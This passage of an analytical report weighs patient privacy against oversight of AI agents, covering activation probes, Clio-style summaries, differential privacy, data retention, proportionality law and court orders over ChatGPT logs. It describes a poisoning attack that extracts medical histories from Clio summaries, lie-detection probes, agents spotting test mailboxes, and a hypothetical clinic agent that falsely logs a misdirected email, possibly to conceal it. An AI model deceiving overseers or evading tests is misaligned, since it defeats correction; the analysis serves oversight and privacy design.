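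Giving an auditor more transcripts in place of activations may also protect the developer while exposing more patient data. Suppose the auditor receives the text of 3,000 of the clinic's sessions instead of activations from 100. The developer keeps its model's internals private, but the auditor can read thirty times as many patients' emails. The substitute is less intrusive for patients only if the additional data is invented or comes from people who agreed to its use.

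### Invented emails, scores and samples

Auditors can protect patients' privacy by running the agent on synthetic data, such as invented emails and calendar entries. This works well for questions that an auditor can turn into a test, such as whether the agent treats two names differently. But synthetic data leaves out the things in real correspondence that nobody thought to invent.

In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed questions for an automated tool to answer about private Claude conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read themselves. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Invented emails could mislead an overseer in the same way, and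 an agent might also recognise an invented mailbox as a test.

An overseer can instead let software score the real sessions, with no human reading them. The main drawback is that mistakes become harder to notice. Anthropic found errors hard to catch in its pilot because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to answer a question about every conversation will always find an answer. If asked about users' attitudes to running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. It will also find fault with a conversation in which the assistant behaved well if it is asked to criticise it.

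Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". The clinic could also have its receptionists check a few dozen scores against patients' emails. They already read those emails as part of their job, so the check wouldn't expose anything to a new reader.

An overseer who keeps the scores and discards the activations loses little as long as the text is kept. Goyal and colleagues recomputed activations from about 20,800 stored transcripts in 2.4 hours of processor time. If the text is discarded too, nobody can apply a better probe later or find out why a score was high.

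A middle course is to inspect only a compressed average of the activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers, and their probes still worked. SIPIT, the text-recovery algorithm, needs the activations at every token, so it could not recover the reply from such an average. The average might still reveal facts about the user, as other compressed activations do.

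Sampling reduces the number of people exposed. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie suggests that operators sample low-risk events and apply stricter safeguards as the stakes rise, up to human review before an agent takes an important action. Suppose the clinic's agent misdirects one email in a thousand. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, and reading 3,000 raises that to 95 percent. That is enough to estimate an error rate, but a 1 percent sample will miss any particular session 99 times out of 100.

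### Summaries of thousands of chats

Anthropic built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes its four stages. A small model answers a question about each chat, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar answers and drops any group below a minimum size. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each group, and another model grades the summary for privacy. With a similar tool, an overseer of clinics might learn that many patients reschedule because of side effects, without learning who they are.

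These protections depend on models following instructions. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that identifying details could remain if several stages fail together, and that summaries could expose sensitive facts about a whole community.

Annamalai and colleagues showed that an attacker could cause such failures deliberately. They planted chats designed to end up in the same group as a target's chat and make the summary repeat the target's details. In tests with invented medical chats on a local copy of the system, they extracted the target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom.

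Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth attempting. The attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the study's dates, and those chats would have to get through random sampling and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published results, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know enough about a study to attempt it. A stranger would probably find the attack impractical, as Anthropic argues, but each additional research partner weakens that argument.

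*Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee in place of these layered precautions. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what anyone publishes. Take two collections of chats, D and D′, that differ in a single chat, and let M be the method that turns a collection into summaries. For every set S of possible results, the method must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

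where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the patient's chat can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. Urania achieves this by grouping chats with a differentially private algorithm and writing its summaries from keywords that are common across many chats. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to image-generation chats that the researchers could not view, and reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a method without the guarantee.

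If the guarantee covers one chat at a time, it protects the patient's brother less when several emails mention him. With three such emails, the ε for him is three times as large.

The guarantee also makes the summaries useless for investigating a single session, because the results are almost the same with or without the patient's chat. Clio has no such guarantee, but it has a similar limit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer. Anthropic's pilot also left out its business and API customers, so it would not have covered an agent that a clinic had built on Claude.

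### Secure rooms and cryptographic proofs

If investigators have to read the original material, a secure room can stop them from taking copies away. The closest real example is the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which took place at OpenAI's offices. Its tight limits came from the agreement with OpenAI, not from working on site. An EU court has approved a remote version, a virtual data room, for a company's sensitive documents. Either kind of room protects the patient from later leaks, but the investigators still read her email.

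A secure enclave could keep the overseer from reading the clinic's emails. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs approved code on data hidden even from the machine's owner. The overseer could send in a probe, run it on the emails and receive only scores. The overseer would still have trouble with unexplained scores, and everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cryptographic proofs go further by letting a developer prove a fact without handing over the evidence. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer to a query, without revealing the model's weights. That would address the kind of manipulation for which Goyal and colleagues found activations so valuable. But so far, such proofs have required a lot of computation for large models.

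An audit that takes less computation may still require just as many patient records. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), an auditor checks a developer's claim about how a model performs on a population. To detect a discrepancy of size g, the auditor needs a number of records proportional to 1/g² but evaluates the model on only about 1/g records. For a discrepancy of 1 percent, ignoring constant factors, the auditor evaluates the model on 100 records but must still collect 10,000 and send them all to the model's owner. If the parties can use a program that generates artificial records, about 100 calls to it are enough.

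Any proof also requires someone to state precisely what it should prove. A developer could prove that its agent emailed only addresses on an approved list, but nobody has defined "did not deceive the patient" precisely enough to prove it.

### How long does the evidence last?

Investigators can replay a session only if someone has kept its text. In August 2025, Anthropic extended its storage period to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats. Plushcap (2025) notes that the change did not apply to business services or the API. Plushcap describes the longer period as opt-in, while Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes it as opt-out. Users had to choose by late September. Anthropic's privacy policy has changed since then, and ConductAtlas records a version in force from 8 July 2026.

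Developers' rules on how long they kept user data differed widely in 2025. Anthropic stored consumers' Claude chats for 30 days if they refused to let it train on them, but if its safety systems flagged a chat, it could keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI generally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

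A fault that emerges after six weeks may be impossible to replay from a developer's API records, while a consumer's chat about a relative could remain available for years. Keeping every session for five years would let investigators replay such faults, but it would compromise every user's privacy. A less intrusive arrangement would delete ordinary sessions quickly and keep a session only if a probe or a user flags it or someone complains about it. Investigators would lose any session that was not flagged in time.

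Navaie proposes giving agents short-lived memory and logging each step's tool, purpose, data fields and outcome, so that investigators can reconstruct events. If an agent sent medication details to the wrong address, the log would show that it did, but probably wouldn't contain enough information to work out why.

### What does "equally effective" mean?

Almost every measure described above is less effective than inspection in some way, so the necessity step depends on how much loss of effectiveness the law tolerates. *Necessity and proportionality* (Bilchitz, 2014) contrasts two readings of that step.

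On the strict reading, a less intrusive measure counts only if it achieves the aim equally well. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, adds that it must do so at no extra cost. The court took this approach in 2004, in a case about the route of the separation barrier near Palestinian villages. It accepted the army's view that the alternative routes would provide less security, so the army's route passed the necessity step. The court then rejected much of that route at the balancing step.

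Courts don't always apply the test so strictly. Germany had banned sweets made mainly of puffed rice and cocoa powder because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held the ban unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well. Bilchitz points out that this can't be literally true, since a ban prevents every mistaken purchase, while some people don't read labels.

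Bilchitz prefers a looser reading, taken from Canada's Supreme Court. In a 2009 case about a religious community that objected to photographs on driving licences, the court considered whether an alternative would achieve the government's aim "in a real and substantial manner". Such an alternative can rule out the original measure if the gain for the right justifies the loss of effectiveness. Even under this looser test, the court upheld the photograph rule, because licences without photographs would have weakened protection against identity theft too much.

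Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German court, objects that this brings balancing into the necessity step and makes decisions less predictable. Bilchitz replies that the court only compares the available measures with one another at that step, and leaves the question of whether even the best of them is worth the harm to the final stage. A law that let police kill a thief when nothing else would save the property might pass the necessity step, but should fail at the final stage.

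EU law falls between the two readings. The Court of Justice rejects a measure if its aim can "reasonably be achieved just as effectively" by less restrictive means, which sounds strict, although the word "reasonably" leaves some room. In the Lithuanian case on inferred sensitive data, the court said that an authority's lack of resources cannot justify interfering with fundamental rights, which is hard to reconcile with Barak's view on cost. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, find that the court's data protection rulings still leave questions open. The problem hardly arises in American civil litigation, since a federal judge has held that discovery need not take the least burdensome form.

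In the lie-detection results with 3,000 transcripts and the largest probes, one hidden layer gave an average score of 0.981 and all six tested layers gave 0.993. The strict reading would let an overseer demand all six layers for a gain of 0.012, while on the looser reading one would be enough. The looser reading seems better here, because such a small gain would disappear as soon as the model told an unfamiliar kind of lie.

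### An incident that invented data cannot reproduce

Suppose the clinic's agent sends the patient's medication details to her employer and records the message in its log as an appointment reminder. The false entry might be a mistake or an attempt at concealment, so the developer wants to examine the agent's activations. The developer tests the agent on 500 invented emails, and the agent handles them all correctly. When the developer reruns the original session with the patient's real email and the stored note, the agent repeats the fault ten times out of ten. When the developer changes the name and the drug and removes the mention of a brother in hospital, the agent repeats the fault four times out of ten.

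On the strict reading, the altered email is less effective than the original, so the developer may use the original. On the looser reading, four faults in ten runs may be enough to trace the cause, and the developer should start with the altered email. The developer could then use the original if the cause seemed to lie in the replaced words. If the altered email never triggered the fault, it would not serve the aim in a real and substantial manner, and both readings would permit the original.

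However, a person or program has to read the original email to alter it. The clinic is the natural choice, since it already holds the email and could prepare the altered version before the developer sees anything.

Under either reading, the developer could not search other patients' emails without some reason to think they contributed to the fault. The readings could differ on where the work takes place. Investigators can run the same tests on the same email in a secure room, so a developer's request to copy the email to its own offices should normally fail the necessity test. On Barak's version, however, the expense of setting up the room would be enough for the request to pass, and a developer could avoid almost any safeguard by showing that it costs money.

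The outcome also depends on how the overseer describes its aim. Explaining why this message reached this employer requires the original session, but the altered email might be enough if the aim is to stop agents from mislabelling messages. Barak observes that the more narrowly a court defines a measure's purpose, the harder it is to find a gentler alternative. The developer should therefore have to state what decision the investigation will inform before it asks for the original email, so that it cannot choose an aim that only that email would satisfy.

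## What have courts ordered when AI chat logs were wanted as evidence?

Litigants want original conversations for the same reason investigators do, and American courts have ordered AI companies to hand over millions of them. The leading case is the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The court first barred OpenAI from deleting chats, then ordered it to produce 20 million of them, although the company had offered a narrower search. The chats came from ordinary ChatGPT users, but an agent's logs and memory contain the same kind of text, and a litigant could request them under the same rules.

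### An order to keep what users had deleted

In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, newspapers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They need its past answers to show how often this happens, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including chats that users had erased. The newspapers raised the problem in January 2025, and on 13 May the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025). The order covered consumer accounts and much of the traffic through OpenAI's API, so it could have applied to a clinic's agent built on an OpenAI model.

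On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's request to overturn the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may well do so, but nobody could tell which ones, so OpenAI had to keep everyone's deleted chats, including conversations about illness.

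Nobody outside OpenAI read the chats at this stage, so preservation was much less intrusive than disclosure. But deletion was the one safeguard users controlled, and they lost it because of a lawsuit they had no part in. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep those it had already set aside.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

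OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations in compressed storage and could not search their text without decompressing them, so both sides agreed to use a sample. The newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The newspapers then asked the court for 120 million but eventually settled for 20 million. In August they chose the conversations from a list of metadata, without seeing what was in them.

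The newspapers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were relevant to their claims. If that share is p, a random sample of n conversations should contain about np relevant ones. When p is this small, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96/√(np), as a fraction of p.

| Sample | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error, as a share of the rate |
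|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | 1.7 to 0.7 percent |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | 5.7 to 2.3 percent |
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | 13.9 to 5.7 percent |

Suppose the true rate of copying is one in 100,000 conversations. A sample of 20 million would normally give an estimate between 0.86 and 1.14 in 100,000, which is precise enough to show whether copying is common. It would be less useful to a small newspaper that wanted to measure the copying of its own articles. Cutting the sample from 1.4 billion to 20 million made the margin of error about eight times as wide but exposed one-seventieth as many conversations. That seems a good trade-off, and the parties negotiated it.

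### OpenAI's offer to search

In October 2025 the newspapers demanded the whole sample. OpenAI offered instead to search it for passages from their articles and hand over the matching conversations. For the rest, it would use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to report how people used ChatGPT. By the newspapers' estimate, they would have received between 200 and 1,200 conversations, leaving more than 19.99 million unread.

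OpenAI's main search method was n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that appear in both texts. The parties had used six-word runs to search OpenAI's training data. If ChatGPT changes the sixth and twelfth words of a twelve-word sentence, no six-word run still matches. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the search of the training data could miss articles that someone had paraphrased or quoted only in part. A search of the chats would have the same weakness.

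Another problem was that OpenAI would run the tools. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the other side may then be unable to check whether the results are complete or to test a different theory. The newspapers therefore had reasons to doubt that the offer would work as well as the full sample. But according to OpenAI, they never told the court why the offer would be insufficient, and raised only a vague concern about revealing their lawyers' work.

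Wang had already approved this approach for OpenAI's API logs. At a hearing in May, she told the parties to investigate those logs using classifiers and "non-content information" because of privacy concerns. Businesses usually run their agents through an API, so the clinic could cite that instruction if a litigant demanded its agent's logs.

### The order to hand over everything

On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why users needed more protection than de-identification and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's evidence.

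Wang also relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. A California magistrate judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. This was a weak precedent for the newspapers. As OpenAI pointed out, Anthropic had offered the whole sample voluntarily, so the California judge did not need to decide whether users' privacy should prevent its disclosure. The sentence Wang quoted from the order mentions privacy, but it refers to the publishers' need for privacy while they reviewed the records.

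In its first objection, OpenAI (2025) complained that Wang had not mentioned proportionality. She addressed it on 3 December, when she refused to reconsider. She accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found the burden on them minimal. She also found that every conversation was relevant, because those that reproduced articles related to the newspapers' claims and the rest related to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The next day she ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to a group of authors who were also suing it, although the group had not filed a motion for them.

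Her finding on relevance shows how a company's defence can expose its users' conversations. OpenAI wanted to argue that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news articles. The other side could then ask to see those unrelated conversations, even though they had the least connection to the alleged copying.

### How good were the safeguards?

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He could set them aside only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so he did not have to decide whether he would have issued them himself. As National Law Review explains, he accepted that the smaller sample, de-identification and the protective order together protected users adequately.

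A sample protects an occasional user much better than a frequent one. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and the newspapers had chosen 20 million at random. Each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of disclosure. Someone with 500 conversations would have a 39 percent chance of having at least one disclosed.

De-identification removes names, contact details and numbers that identify people. In its December brief, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the process was not designed to remove private details that do not directly identify anyone. If the clinic's patient had asked ChatGPT to draft her email, the newspapers might have received a version without her name that still mentioned her antidepressant and her brother in hospital. Such details can sometimes identify a person when combined. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times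 reporters identified one of them.

The protective order limits who may read the conversations and what they may do with them. It reduces the risk that a patient's employer will see her chat, but lawyers and experts can still read it. In *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 case on which OpenAI relied, a federal appeals court held a protective order insufficient because it did not prevent the initial disclosure.

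### Are chats like tapped phone calls?

In *Rajaratnam*, defendants accused of insider trading had copies of thousands of phone calls that the government had secretly recorded. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted them for its civil case, and a trial judge ordered the defendants to hand them over. The appeals court held that the judge had exceeded his discretion. Hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings, and the judge had not limited disclosure to relevant conversations.

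Stein distinguished the case on two grounds. The wiretaps may have been illegal, whereas nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep the chats. The callers also did not know that anyone was recording them. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* quotes his view that users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which weakened their privacy interests.

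These differences are real, but they don't resolve the appeals court's other concern. The court had objected to disclosing irrelevant and potentially very personal calls because doing so would serve no legitimate interest, and that objection applies to lawful recordings too. Wang's broad finding on relevance was therefore essential to the result. If she had found only 1,200 conversations relevant, the newspapers would have needed another reason to see the others.

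A New York court took the narrower approach in 2021 in *Nichols v. Noom*, a case about a weight-loss app. It ordered a search for relevant chats and refused to give the plaintiffs unfiltered ones, which might discuss users' food anxieties and other stresses. Wang distinguished *Noom* because the chats outside the search results were irrelevant there, unlike in OpenAI's case.

OpenAI also accused the court of inconsistency. Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which the Times said would reveal confidential reporting. OpenAI asked why the court protected a party's information but not similar information belonging to people outside the case. One possible answer is that journalists have a recognised privilege for confidential reporting, while American law gives no such privilege to someone who tells a chatbot about her debts. That would explain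 the difference, but it doesn't help the people outside the case, who were also the only ones affected without lawyers to represent them in it.

### No duty to choose the gentlest method

OpenAI's other main argument was that Wang should have adopted its search proposal because it was less burdensome. Federal Rule 26(b)(2)(C)(i) requires a court to limit discovery if a party can obtain the material from another source that is more convenient, less burdensome or less expensive. OpenAI read the rule to mean that Wang had to at least consider its proposal. Stein found no authority that required her to order the least burdensome method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's. In a passage quoted by *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he wrote that she had adequately explained why she ordered production of the whole sample, and that this was enough.

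A court applying the European necessity test would have had to compare the two methods. On the strict reading, the newspapers might have won, because n-gram matching misses paraphrases and they could not check OpenAI's classifiers. On the looser reading, OpenAI's offer would have been a serious alternative, particularly if the newspapers' expert had been allowed to design the searches. The American judges held that the law did not require this comparison.

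### What did the brother disclose?

Stein's point about voluntary disclosure fits someone who types a question into ChatGPT, though even some users dispute it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action that two users filed in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent. If they are right, users chose to talk to ChatGPT without knowing who else would read what they wrote.

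It doesn't fit the patient's brother at all. The innocent people on the *Rajaratnam* recordings had chosen to speak on the phone, but the brother never dealt with the clinic or its agent. If a secretly recorded caller has a stronger claim to privacy because he did not choose to be recorded, the brother's claim should be at least as strong.

On the other side, his sister was free to tell people where he was, and courts often hear witnesses repeat what they know about someone else. A lawyer who read the de-identified line would also be unlikely to recognise him. No court could hold a hearing for everyone mentioned in 20 million conversations, but that is a reason to disclose fewer conversations, since the people in them cannot object one by one.

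Disclosure would be even harder to call voluntary if the records came from an agent. The patient wrote to her clinic, the clinic gave the email to its agent, and the agent sent the text to the developer. A judge who called this voluntary would have to mean the clinic's choice rather than the patient's.

### What happened after the handover

In January 2026, Stein had counted the small sample of 20 million conversations as a safeguard. About two months later, in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that the parties had to agree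 on a way to de-identify these logs too. The order brought the total to 108 million, not far below the 120 million that the newspapers had once requested.

In the same order, Wang found that an OpenAI representative, Vinnie Monaco, had not prepared properly for his deposition (sworn questioning before trial). She ordered OpenAI to make him available again.

On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. Their allegations remain unproven. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they say that OpenAI deleted chats and for two years concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. They also allege that OpenAI already held 78 million de-identified chats while it was arguing about how hard it would be to prepare a sample. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась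 под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, a report on a Russian technology site, adds their allegation that OpenAI redacted the data it delivered so heavily that it was unfit for analysis.

The newspapers want legal fees and a finding about what the chats support, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations. Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for further briefs by 17 July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have been published since.

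If the allegations are true, they weaken the case for letting a company search its own records, because OpenAI's October 2025 offer depended on the newspapers trusting its account of what it could search and what it found. If OpenAI replaced too many words in the chats, the redaction may have protected users' privacy but destroyed the evidence that justified exposing their chats. A court could test this by having a neutral expert compare a few hundred redacted chats with the originals, which would expose far fewer people than ordering a new sample.

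An earlier episode raises similar doubts about secure rooms. OpenAI had given the newspapers two virtual machines, remote computers on which they could search its training data. Cen and colleagues recount that the programs and search results on one machine were lost after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on them. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine. If the company under inspection runs the secure room, investigators depend on that company to preserve their work.

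### One attacker's chats, open to everyone

The chats in the copyright case went to lawyers and experts. In December 2026 another court ordered the publication of the chats of one user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February that year Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had then opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing OpenAI in California, alleging negligence.

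The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations were already evidence, and the dispute was about whether the public could read them. On 3 December, District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). To keep them secret, OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access to court records, and Corley found that it had not. She allowed the parties to withhold tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and gave them 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for keeping those passages sealed.

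The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because the case is partly about how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems and allegedly asked for violent sexual fantasies.

OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts when companies may disclose the contents of their users' communications. Corley held that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI or another company could still make a better argument. An email provider's duties under the law are much clearer, so whether the law covers an agent that stores a copy of someone's emails could become important.

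She also rejected OpenAI's "vague reference" to privacy law in British Columbia, noting that the motions had been pending for more than a month and nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which had to make its own case, but it is weaker evidence that nobody's privacy was at stake. A relative or classmate whom the attacker had mentioned would have needed to know about the mention, learn of a motion in a Californian court and respond within weeks.

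The Tumbler Ridge order is nonetheless easier to justify than the order for 20 million chats. It concerned one person's conversations, which were central to the claims, and journalists had already published some of them. It exposes the chats more, since anyone can read them, but it affects far fewer people. Corley also examined particular kinds of content and decided what to withhold, which no judge could do for the chats of millions of strangers.

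### When courts refuse to look inside

Litigants who ask for a program's source code have had much less success. TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes, calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the defendant had left some of the DNA than if someone else had. Defendants have asked for the source code to check how the program calculates this ratio. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

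In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California appeals court refused in 2015 to order disclosure of a DNA-analysis program's source code, reasoning that the defence could assess the program from published descriptions and validation studies. But a description leaves many decisions to the programmers, so two programs that follow the same description can give different results.

A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in *State v. Pickett* in 2021. It noted that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence also pointed to a similar program, FST, which was designed to leave out some genetic data, and this turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation didn't mention the omission, and defence lawyers learned of it only because a federal judge had ordered the release of FST's source code in an earlier case.

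Cen and colleagues call the underlying problem the privatization of proof. A company can insist that its opponent show a need for access while withholding the information needed to do so. The defendant in *Pickett* could show that need because someone else had already looked inside a similar program. A person harmed by a new kind of agent might have no such example.

In the TrueAllele cases, the company that stood to lose from disclosure usually kept its secrets, while the users behind the 20 million ChatGPT chats did not. The contrast is uncomfortable, although the TrueAllele cases were mostly about criminal evidence under state rules and cannot be compared directly with a federal copyright case. The company could explain its interests to the judge, but the users had to rely on OpenAI, which had its own reasons to resist disclosure.

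### Whose risk does the judge count?

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test, drawing on relevance, necessity and proportionality, to help judges resolve such disputes before trial. The test starts from the legal claim, because what the plaintiff has to prove sets a baseline for access. The judge can then assess whether and how much the company's control of the evidence has kept the plaintiff from proving it, and whether the requested access is reasonable.

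The test also relies on the idea that one kind of access can often replace another, which Cen later helped to measure with Goyal and Ho. A company that considers its source code too sensitive to share could offer test results or supervised testing instead. The judge can therefore compare several options, weighing each one's benefit to the party seeking access against its risk to the party providing it.

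A simple inequality can express that comparison. Let b be the benefit to the requesting party and r the risk to the producing party, measured on the same scale. Moving from a narrower form of access (1) to a fuller one (2) is worthwhile if

b₂ − b₁ > r₂ − r₁

Suppose a publisher wants to know how often a chatbot reproduces its books. The scores below are invented.

| Form of access | Benefit to the publisher | Risk to the developer | Risk to people in the chats |
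|---|---|---|---|
| The developer searches the chats and hands over matches | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| The publisher's expert runs searches on the developer's servers and takes away only counts and matches | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| The publisher receives every chat in the sample | 20 | 4 | 12 |

If the judge counts only the developer's risk, the publisher should receive every chat. Moving from the first option to the second adds 4 points of benefit and 1 of risk, and moving to the third adds another 2 points of benefit and 1 of risk. If the judge also counts the risk to the people in the chats, the second option, in which the publisher's expert works on the developer's servers, is still better than the first because it adds 4 points of benefit and 3 of risk. But giving the publisher every chat then adds only 2 more points of benefit and 9 of risk, so the judge should choose the second option.

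Judges can rarely put numbers on these things, but they still have to decide whose risk belongs on the right-hand side. Cen and colleagues include privacy among the risks a producing party may raise, but they are wary of it, noting that OpenAI invoked its users' privacy to resist disclosure after training its models on their chats. It is reasonable to doubt OpenAI as a spokesman for its users, but that doubt doesn't make the users' own risk any smaller.

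If courts consider privacy only when the producing party raises it, protection for the patient's brother depends on a developer's litigation strategy. In a 1987 case involving the Times, the federal appeals court in New York made the trial judge mainly responsible for protecting third parties, because they are usually not in court. A judge who took that duty seriously would include the risk to them in the comparison even if neither side mentioned it.

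## What limits have courts set on monitoring everyone?

The newspapers' lawyers obtained the 20 million ChatGPT conversations through a lawsuit. A developer could monitor far more by running a probe on every agent session as it happens. That would be bulk monitoring, the collection or scanning of everyone's data without suspicion of any particular person. No court appears to have ruled on such a probe, but courts have ruled on phone records, airline bookings, internet cables and location data. In Europe, judges accept some scanning of everyone's data if the threat is serious enough or the scan reveals little enough. They require more safeguards as officials come closer to reading about a particular person.

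### Keeping everyone's phone records

In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the EU ordered phone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. The EU Court of Justice struck the law down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

The law passed the early steps of the proportionality test. Fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, and the records helped investigators, even though some criminals could use services the law did not cover. The law failed on necessity because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and barely regulated who could see the records. It did not require prior review, meaning approval by a court or independent body before anyone accessed the records.

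The Court also found that records without content could be very revealing, since together they could show where people lived, where they went every day and whom they knew. An agent's action log is similar. A reader would learn a good deal from a log showing that the clinic's agent wrote to a patient, a psychiatrist and a pharmacy within ten minutes, even without the text of the emails.

Several countries kept their national retention laws. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that states could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, even serious crime. States could order companies to keep records for particular groups or places if objective evidence linked those groups or places to serious crime. Except in urgent cases, the police needed prior review to access the records. They also had to inform the people concerned once doing so would no longer harm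 the investigation.

Some governments objected that they had lost a tool they needed for national security. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the subject again on 6 October 2020, in two judgments on British, French and Belgian laws. One judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, sets different conditions for different kinds of monitoring.

| Measure | Whose data | When a state may use it | Independent review |
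|---|---|---|---|
| General retention of traffic and location data | Everyone's | During a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, for a limited period | A court or independent body must be able to stop it |
| Automated analysis of that data | Everyone's | Only during such a threat | The same |
| Real-time collection | That of a person with a suspected link to terrorism | When strictly necessary | In advance, or shortly afterwards in an emergency |

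The row on automated analysis concerns a French law that let the government order providers to run algorithms over their networks' data to look for signs of a terrorist threat. The algorithms did not identify anyone, and officials could obtain a name only after an alert. The Court still treated the scan itself as a particularly serious interference, because it covered every user, including the great majority the algorithms never flagged.

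It also set conditions for the algorithms. Their criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must regularly check that the criteria still work. A person must re-examine each alert before the authorities act against anyone. The authorities must also publish general information about the scanning and notify anyone they single out for closer analysis once it is safe to do so.

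This is the closest precedent for legally requiring developers to run a probe. In both cases, a private company scans everyone's data on its own systems and passes on only the alerts. If the precedent applied in full, the EU could require always-on probes only during a serious threat to national security. A search for agents preparing to attack a power grid might qualify, but a search for agents that mislead patients about their appointments would not.

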